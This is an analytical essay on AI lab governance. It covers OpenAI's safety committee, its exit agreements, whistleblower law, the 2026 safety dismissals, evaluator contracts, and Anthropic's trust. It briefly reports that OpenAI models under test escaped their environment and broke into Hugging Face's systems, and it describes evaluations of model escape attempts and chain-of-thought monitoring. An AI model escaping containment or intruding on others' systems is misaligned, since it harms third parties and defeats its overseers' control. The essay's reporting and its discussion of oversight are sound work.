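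Under the agreement, directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they deal with "safety and security issues", but OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count. Releasing a model with dangerous capabilities presumably does, but it is less clear whether setting a budget for alignment research or signing a contract with the Pentagon would. If nobody classifies such a decision as a safety issue, the directors can weigh profits as usual and the committee may never see it.

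An incident in 2026 showed why the committee needs information early. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that the test did not need to stop. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about this or about earlier containment failures. Because the models had not been released, the committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, but its authority over development might have if someone had told it in time. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation, and Bonta's office has opened its own.

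### Paul Christiano joins the board

On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. He also joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

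Christiano joined OpenAI's board without softening his views on AI risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

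On a hopeful reading, OpenAI has given one of its best-informed critics a share in the power to stop its releases. Christiano can interpret technical evidence that most directors would have to take on trust, which should increase the committee's real authority even if it never hires anyone. His threat to resign is also unusually strong, because his reputation is useful to OpenAI only while he stays, and resigning in protest would probably harm the company more than refusing to join would have.

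*OpenAI Report Card* is much more critical of Christiano's appointment. OpenAI's agreements with the two states required a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI appointed him about six weeks before the deadline, during the uproar over Hugging Face. The review calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it looks like public relations. Christiano is one of 11 directors, and nine of the others still sit on both boards. On this reading, OpenAI got most of the benefit on the day it announced the appointment, while Christiano has to wait to see whether he has any influence.

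The appointment also limits Christiano's work for the American government. He advises its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, and will now recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from everything to do with OpenAI.

The deadline explains why OpenAI appointed somebody, but not why it chose Christiano. A company that wanted only to comply could have found a less troublesome director, perhaps another bank executive, so a purely cynical reading is hard to accept. Still, OpenAI may have wanted good publicity as well as his expertise. The committee's next few decisions should be more informative than the appointment. If the committee gets its own staff, or publishes its reasons for delaying a model, Christiano will probably have made a difference.

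### The missing report and the planned share listing

Christiano's appointment seems to have settled the question of the second director. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) require at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the company's board. California's slightly different wording requires a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could have meant someone already on it in 2025. But even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano meets the requirement.

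OpenAI's company must publish a report at least once a year to demonstrate progress towards the mission. It had not published its first by early September 2026, and there is no sign of one since, although the restructuring's first anniversary passed in late October. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed models, what resources the committee had, and how the company would carry out the Charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival. The promise is still on OpenAI's website, and the California agreement requires the company to publish the Charter, but OpenAI has said little about how it would keep the promise.

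OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a listing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). The investment research firm Sacra reports that the company is aiming for 2027 and that Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing AI safety.

A listing would not in itself end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit keeps its power over appointments as long as it holds its special shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to create most other kinds of shares that can vote for directors. Critics want more certainty. The Economic Security Project published a coalition's request that, before the listing, Bonta review the nonprofit's governance and have an independent expert value its assets.

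The pressure on everyone involved would probably grow, however. At the $852 billion valuation that Sacra reports, a delay that cut the share price by 5 per cent would cost shareholders about $43 billion. The nonprofit would lose roughly $10 billion of that, about ten times the minimum it planned in March to spend over the following year. Although its directors must disregard such losses when making safety decisions, they would see the share price every day.

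Employees would find it easier to sell shares, as some already have in a private sale of about $7 billion. A safety researcher might then lose less money by resigning, since she could sell her vested shares first. Another revolt like that of 2023 would also be less likely, because fewer people's fortunes would depend on the same week's events. A future board that wanted to dismiss a chief executive might therefore find it easier to do so.

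## OpenAI's exit agreements and the legal protection of staff who speak out

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) in stages. Until May 2024, researchers who resigned could lose even their vested equity. The news site Vox reported that month that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused risked this loss.

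### How the exit terms worked

New employees signed papers requiring them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested equity. A general release is often just a waiver of legal claims, so few people seem to have given it much thought. But the document they received on leaving also included an indefinite promise not to criticise the company and a confidentiality clause that covered the agreement itself.

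OpenAI gave at least two departing employees only seven days to sign their exit agreements. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another former employee refused the first version and found a lawyer, OpenAI warned him that he would be shut out of future share sales, which were the main way to turn shares in a private company into cash.

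The exit agreements are closer to textbook hold-up than the compute pledge was. The employees had already done the work, and OpenAI used its control over their payment to get a promise that most of them had not knowingly agreed to give. The original papers were an incomplete contract because they required employees to sign a later agreement without setting out its terms, and OpenAI then decided those terms.

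Companies normally defer pay to keep people working. Someone whose shares vest over four years has a reason to stay, but once the shares have vested, the employer has no further leverage over her. OpenAI's terms gave it leverage over people after they had left. Suppose a researcher has $1 million of vested equity and would give up her freedom to criticise the company for no less than $300,000. An ordinary employer would have to pay her at least that much for her silence, so she would turn down an offer of $100,000. OpenAI could offer nothing and leave her unsure whether it would cancel her equity. In the table, she puts the chance of that at 50 per cent and values her freedom to speak at $300,000.

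| | If she signs | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary employer offers $100,000 | $1.1 million | $1.3 million | Refuse |
| OpenAI might cancel her equity | $1 million | $0.8 million | Sign |

She will sign if she thinks the chance of cancellation is above 30 per cent. If she had $2 million of equity, 15 per cent would be enough, so the threat works best against the people who have earned the most equity. If a ban on selling halves what the shares are worth to her, it has the same effect as a 50 per cent chance of cancellation. A ban would also let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity.

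*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later counted the safety staff leaving OpenAI, refused to sign the company's exit agreement although he risked losing nearly $2 million. If he thought he had a 50% chance of losing the money, he must have valued his freedom to speak at almost $1 million.

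The confidentiality clause may have done as much damage as the threat to equity. People who signed could not warn recruits about the agreement, let alone criticise how OpenAI had treated its safety teams, so the company risked less by breaking a promise.

### What OpenAI reversed

Altman apologised the day after the report. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Kwon told employees that the provision had been there since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published a separation letter signed by Kwon that stated the requirement, and 2023 papers signed by Altman that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. The emails to departing staff show that other people at OpenAI knew about the threat and were using it that spring, even if Altman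 and Kwon had signed the documents without reading every clause.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released people from past promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". That exception probably matters most for senior people who negotiated their own terms. OpenAI said it expected former employees to go on selling shares at the same price as everyone else, but it had not yet promised that critics could always take part in the sales.

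OpenAI reversed its exit terms in less than a week, whereas the alignment team never got its compute. The most likely reason is that the exit terms threatened almost everyone who still worked at OpenAI, and the company needed their future work, while the shortage of compute affected only one small team.

Some evidence counts against the hold-up reading. OpenAI does not seem to have cancelled anyone's equity, and the duty to sign a release was in the original papers. OpenAI also had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement would have protected them without stopping anyone from criticising the company.

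### The complaint to the securities regulator

The controversy then spread to the contracts of people who still worked at OpenAI. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. Their law firm summarised the alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). According to the firm, OpenAI's agreements

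- made no exception to the ban on disparagement for reports to the SEC
- required the company's consent before anyone gave confidential information to federal authorities
- required employees to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law
- made employees give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities law violations. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) notes that the regulations also cover private companies. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect OpenAI's agreements, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees about their rights.

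OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The Washington Post (2024) could not find out whether the SEC had opened an investigation. In August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long worked on whistleblower law, asked Altman for the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities and how many had received it.

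Even a successful complaint would have had limited value to safety staff, because the SEC protects people who report possible fraud on investors, and a lab can build a dangerous model without defrauding them.

### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs made a broader appeal on 4 June 2024. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there all signed anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were still unregulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

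1. Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

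Saunders, one of the signatories, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the principles should work without anyone having to trust the company to handle a concern properly on its own. Hassabis had wanted his early safety arrangements with Google to work in much the same way.

The labs have come closest to meeting the letter's first request. OpenAI had dropped its standard non-disparagement clause before the letter appeared. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce past non-disparagement agreements against people raising safety concerns, and in its October 2024 safety policy it promised not to use such agreements to discourage people from raising those concerns in future. Google DeepMind does not seem to have made a similar public promise.

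The second request has been only partly met. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and has published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic's 2024 policy let staff anonymously report breaches of that policy. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. But none of these arrangements clearly includes the independent organisation that the signatories wanted.

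The third request is harder to judge because it partly asks for a change of culture. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic can criticise their employers more freely than the old agreements allowed, but still have a duty of confidentiality. No frontier lab seems to have accepted the fourth request, which would let employees decide when official channels have failed.

### Whistleblower law in late 2026

Since then, California and the European Union have passed laws that protect some AI whistleblowers, and Congress has considered one. British law matters too, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

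| | California's SB 53 | European Union | Britain | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Employees and many other workers | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, now including the AI Act | Breaches of law, dangers to anyone's health or safety, and some other wrongdoing | Breaches of federal law involving AI, poor responses to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could allow theft of advanced AI |
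| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or certain colleagues who can investigate | The employer or the authorities, and sometimes the public | The employer or a designated regulator, and others under stricter conditions | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can act |
| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Interim relief and compensation under national law | Compensation with no upper limit | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

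SB 53 covers many safety staff but few others. An engineer on a product team who found a suppressed test result would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. For SB 53 to apply, the reported risk must also be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

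The law does have useful procedures. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees about their rights. A large developer must send monthly updates on its investigation to employees who report anonymously, and pass their reports to directors every quarter. In court, an employee need only show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

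That rule matters because motives are hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have enforced its old exit terms against a safety researcher who took a qualifying warning to the attorney general, though the terms might still have stopped her from giving the same warning to a newspaper.

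European law gives more protection to people who go public. A 2019 directive protects them if the authorities have failed to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The employer must prove that any later punishment had another cause, and employees cannot sign these rights away. The AI Act extended the directive to breaches of the act itself from August 2026. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so someone who reports a neglected danger may also be reporting a breach. Researchers in San Francisco can send information to the EU's AI Office, but would probably struggle to get a European court to reverse a dismissal in California.

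Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. Grassley and five other senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate in May 2025. It was still in its first committee in June 2026, according to the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but these do not appear to have become law. The research institute LawAI points out that the congressman behind the House version had also led an effort to override state AI laws. If Congress did both, employees would gain protection for their reports but lose some of the laws whose violation they could report.

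In OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill to California's SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure. The difference would have mattered in the Hugging Face incident if, as they imagine, an employee had foreseen that OpenAI's models might escape and had warned the government. Current federal law might not have protected her. SB 53 would have protected her only if she had reasonable grounds to expect a disaster on the scale it specifies, whereas the test under the federal bill would be whether the danger was substantial and specific.

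The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, but *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) warns that an employer could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. The paper also notes that the bill omits outside evaluators who test a lab's models but are not its contractors, and that it does not explicitly protect employees' visas.

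It does not mention equity either, although equity was what OpenAI threatened to take away. Double back pay may also amount to little, because American courts usually subtract what the employee has earned elsewhere. Suppose a lab dismisses a researcher with a $400,000 salary and cancels $2 million of her vested equity, and she finds an equally good job after three months. She has lost $100,000 in salary, so she gets $200,000. Unless the court also compensates her for the equity, she ends up $1.9 million worse off.

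### What a protected warning cannot obtain

None of these laws gives safety researchers a right to compute or a veto over releases. If the federal bill had been in force in 2024, it might have protected the job of a researcher who told Congress that OpenAI was withholding the promised 20 per cent of its compute. Congress could then have asked questions, as five senators did anyway, but OpenAI would not have had to give her team any compute. Reinstatement would restore her job and seniority, but judges are unlikely to supervise which meetings she attends or whether managers listen to her.

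California's law could indirectly help enforce some promises. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and staff can report violations. If a lab's framework promised its safety researchers a fixed share of compute, they could report a breach to the attorney general. However, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, and the lab can amend the framework as long as it publishes its reasons.

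A researcher has less to lose by carrying out a threat to speak publicly or to officials if the law protects her. A credible threat of that kind improves a team's terms after delivery, as in the worked model. But she can't safely bargain with a protected report. If she offered to keep quiet about a danger in return for more compute, she might be breaking the law, and the public would never get the warning.

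## OpenAI's safety reorganisation and dismissals in 2026

Whistleblower laws mostly protect warnings to officials and managers, but safety staff also share a great deal with private organisations that test AI models, often under informal understandings about what they may reveal. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for how they had handled sensitive information. The researchers replied that they had followed the norms of the time. That summer, OpenAI had reorganised its safety teams and promised outsiders a much closer look at its systems.

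### New reporting lines

The departure of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, became public on 10 July, when Wired reported on a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen told staff the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety teams under a research leader.

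The change could have helped the safety teams or weakened them. A manager in charge of both research and safety can bring safety staff into a project early and may have the authority to change a training run that worries them. But the same manager also has to settle disagreements between the two groups, so some objections may never reach the chief executive or the board. OpenAI does not seem to have promised its safety staff a separate reporting line to either, so the change broke no known agreement.

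In August a dispute began over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, less than six months after hiring Dylan Scandinaro to run its preparedness work. Constantin (2026) relays in *OpenAI preparedness team* that senior staff in existing teams had taken over biological and cyber risks, and that the company described this as streamlining before its share listing. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

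OpenAI replied on 18 August that it had not disbanded the team. A spokesperson said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The newspaper and the company largely agree about who does the work, and mostly disagree about whether several specialists with the same boss still count as a team.

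Who can compare all of a model's risks and object to its launch matters more than the name. Constantin concluded that no single team had all the information any more. Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority goes to whoever has the information. If so, dividing it between specialists probably moved some authority up to Jain and Glaese.

### Robinson's resignation and the three dismissals

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He left in late September after three and a half years, according to a spokesperson's comment in 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026). On 3 October he explained why in *The Atlantic*, writing that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (quoted in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He argued that OpenAI's method of releasing models and then fixing the problems guarantees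 periodic failures that get bigger as the models become more capable. OpenAI said it continued to strengthen its safety practices.

Robinson's complaint was about how much care the work needs, and he does not seem to have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to him, so his case fits a sincere disagreement about risk better than hold-up. He had probably left before the dismissals, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and the dismissals. OpenAI's exit terms have changed since 2024, which may have made his essay easier to write, because the old terms would have put his vested shares at risk.

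The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the newspaper reported that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

All three had experience that helped OpenAI work with outsiders. Tomek Korbak, who had worked at Anthropic, studied chain-of-thought monitoring, which means searching for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Mikita Balesni worked on the same problem and had helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Jasmine Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company has a model's risks under control.

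After the summer's Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company. Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its findings in late August. About a month later, Korbak says, a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

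### The letter and OpenAI's answer

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they gave their account of the dismissals and asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI answered on X the next day. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) and The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) quote the main parts of its statement.

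| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, and raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it | Balesni believes it was for putting safety above the company's near-term interests | Which policies each of them allegedly broke, and how |
| Contact with METR | No public link between METR and the dismissals | OpenAI told Korbak, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job | What he shared, and whether anyone had told him not to |
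| Work with other AI companies | No specific claim | Balesni coordinated with directors and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents | The documents, and what the executives had approved |
| An executive's email | No specific claim | Wang had access for recruiting, had asked IT to end it, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes | The access records |
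| A leak to the news site The Information | No specific claim | None of the three was the source | Who the source was |
| Anything else | A significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" | They have heard rumours about a board-level memo, but nobody raised it with them | What the further breach was |

The two accounts contradict each other most directly on how settled the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, and its first statement referred to "established company procedures". Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies as the work went on. Both could be right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing confidential information and still, for years, let its staff make exceptions for evaluators they trust.

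OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. It may have good reasons for withholding them, such as protecting colleagues who gave evidence or preparing for a lawsuit. The researchers have an obvious interest in leaving out anything that makes them look bad. Still, their account is specific enough for OpenAI to refute if it is false. If Wang never asked the IT department to remove her access, for example, the company could probably show that.

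The leak may explain why the three accounts have so little in common. On 1 September The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model and suggested that the model might be harder to monitor. A company looking for the source of a leak might search many people's messages and find unrelated breaches. This is speculation, but it would explain how contact with METR, a negotiation with other companies and an opened email led to dismissals in the same week.

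### Custom and the risk of a later reading

Outside evaluation depends on many small judgements. When an investigator asks why a monitoring system missed something, for example, an employee has to decide how much of the system's design to reveal. If a lawyer had to approve every answer, the investigation would take far longer, and the investigator might suspect a cover-up. Korbak and colleagues wrote that close communication was essential to building trust, and that Korbak had upheld norms dating from OpenAI's early days.

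A custom like this is a relational contract, in which managers tolerate frank conversations because they get a more credible evaluation in return. But people rarely write down what their managers merely tolerate, so an employee may be unable to prove later that she had permission. The written confidentiality rule stays in force, and OpenAI decides what it means. OpenAI can also dismiss an at-will employee without first proving a violation.

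During an investigation, the company needs an employee who will talk freely, because an evaluator who gets no answers can report that. Once the report is out, the company already has whatever credibility its openness will bring, and the same frank messages may look like a liability. METR's report came out before the dismissals, which fits this pattern, but the timing is weak evidence because any internal inquiry into the summer's messages would also have taken a few weeks.

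The damage can spread to people who have done nothing unusual. Suppose answering an evaluator's question fully rather than vaguely is worth $20,000 to a researcher, and losing her job would cost her $1 million. She will answer fully as long as she thinks the chance that OpenAI will later dismiss her for it is below 2 per cent. If her estimate rises from 0.1 per cent in September to 5 per cent in October, she will start answering vaguely, even though no written rule has changed.

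Korbak and colleagues said their former coworkers had become afraid to speak, as this example predicts, but nobody has published a measurement of that fear. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. If the Zurich contract experiment is a guide, even strict rules might cause less resentment than flexible ones that managers later interpret narrowly.

### What OpenAI promised the evaluators

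OpenAI was also making concessions on safety that autumn, which is hard to reconcile with a simple loss of influence. It had let METR investigate an embarrassing incident, and on 9 September its nonprofit gave Christiano a seat on the board. The News International's report on Robinson also mentioned a pause in training. A pause could be the biggest concession, depending on how long it lasted and which models it delayed.

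On 12 September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get ongoing, "employee-like" access to OpenAI's internal systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a response to a similar pledge from Anthropic. Competition seems to have helped produce this safety promise, though it often gives labs a reason to break them.

Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for such work. They were meant to let assessors challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. But labs would have time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

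The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much less access. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and on 16 November it named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from that announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

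| Organisation | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to escape their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mostly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and probably its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
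| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, unpaid, with no published results on internal-only models |

METR is on the list, so the researchers' worst fears did not come true. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI as saying that it had recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitoring, and that the two had provisionally agreed to do another such assessment.

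But the access falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its own is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Outsiders can have much more access. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026).

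OpenAI told NPR that the industry had no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He welcomed the pilots but suspected that OpenAI was retreating from that pledge. Like the compute pledge, Altman's promise had no agreed measure, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. If the 2027 assessment gives Transluce much broader access, the pilots will look more like a first step towards keeping the promise.

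The evaluators got one protection that most employees lack. Transluce can publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can explain how redactions limited its conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These rights are a modest commitment device, because OpenAI can still refuse a request but will find it hard to hide the refusal. Transluce will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee.

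The contracts also replace some of the old customs with written rules. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees on the list now have something close to written permission to talk, but the rules restrict the kind of informal contact that the three researchers were defending.

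Less is publicly known about the teams the three left behind. Work on their subject will continue, since Apollo will test whether a model's written reasoning would reveal an attempt to escape control. OpenAI also agreed with the letter's claim that keeping models monitorable requires an industry-wide commitment. It is unclear who, if anyone, has taken over Balesni's work with other companies on such a commitment.

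### Which explanation fits

The summer's changes look mostly like reorganisation. Managers moved teams and changed titles, apparently without cutting jobs, and no evidence has emerged that they had promised those teams a separate status in return for earlier work. Safety staff may still have lost influence. Calling the changes hold-up would require evidence of such a promise, perhaps in the terms on which OpenAI recruited its safety leaders.

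The dismissals are harder to classify as hold-up, which normally means getting better terms from someone who stays. OpenAI instead lost the future work of the three people it dismissed, and much of their existing work was unfinished, including Balesni's negotiations. If this was a hold-up, its targets were the remaining colleagues, who have unvested shares and years of knowledge about OpenAI's systems and may now accept less freedom to talk to outsiders. This explanation works only if the old custom was as generous as the three describe. Ordinary discipline is just as plausible, because companies do dismiss people for mishandling confidential information, and OpenAI claims to have evidence that the letter leaves out.

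Four kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- **Instructions from the time.** If a manager had approved what Korbak told METR, OpenAI changed its reading of the custom after the work was done. If a manager had told him to stop, this was discipline.
- **How OpenAI treated other staff.** Colleagues who shared similar material and kept their jobs would suggest that the company had another motive.
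- **When the inquiry began.** An inquiry that started while OpenAI still needed Korbak for METR's investigation would count against hold-up, since the company would have been risking work it had not yet received.
- **What happened to the remaining staff.** Hold-up predicts tighter limits on their outside contacts with nothing in return, while discipline for a specific breach could leave honest staff as free as before.

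OpenAI has most of this evidence, and the researchers may have some of the messages. The Safety and Security Committee could examine the evidence without publishing anything confidential, and its conclusion would be more useful than another statement from either side.

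## Anthropic's trust, founder ownership and changing safety policy

Property-rights theory suggests that safety staff who can't rely on an employer's promises can protect themselves by owning the company. Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of this. Most of its founders had worked at OpenAI and wanted a lab that took safety more seriously. They started the company in early 2021 and kept shares in it. They already knew how to build large language models and train them on human preferences, and no owner above them could decide what happened to their next ideas.

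The remedy is much weaker for the thousands of people Anthropic has hired since. Its founders now decide what those employees' contracts leave open, so a safety researcher who joined in 2024 depends on the founders much as the founders once depended on OpenAI's managers. Anthropic offered two assurances that could have helped her: an independent trust that would choose most of the directors, and a written policy on when the company would stop building more powerful models.

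### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but shareholders normally choose the directors of such a company, and directors who upset investors may lose their seats. In 2023 Anthropic therefore created Class T stock and gave it to a new Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that the trustees use this stock to elect a growing number of directors. Anthropic tied the increases to dates and to the amount of money it had raised.

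The trust has five seats. Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four people who held seats in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
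- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October.

The fifth seat was empty. Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 for a government job. None of the current four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That may matter less than it would on OpenAI's safety committee, because the trustees choose directors rather than judge models. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Anthropic states explicitly in its securities filing that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. A researcher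 who objects to a release would therefore need the directors to hear about her objection and overrule the managers. The trust could help her only if it had already picked directors willing to do that.

The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board shortly before the share listing, when the trust could fill four of the seven seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, and investors with preferred shares had elected one director. One of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. Its appointees therefore held three of the six filled seats, and Dario Amodei could break a tie. The trust seems to have had all four directors for only a few weeks, because it appointed one of them, Novartis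 chief executive Vas Narasimhan, in April.

### Who can change or end the trust

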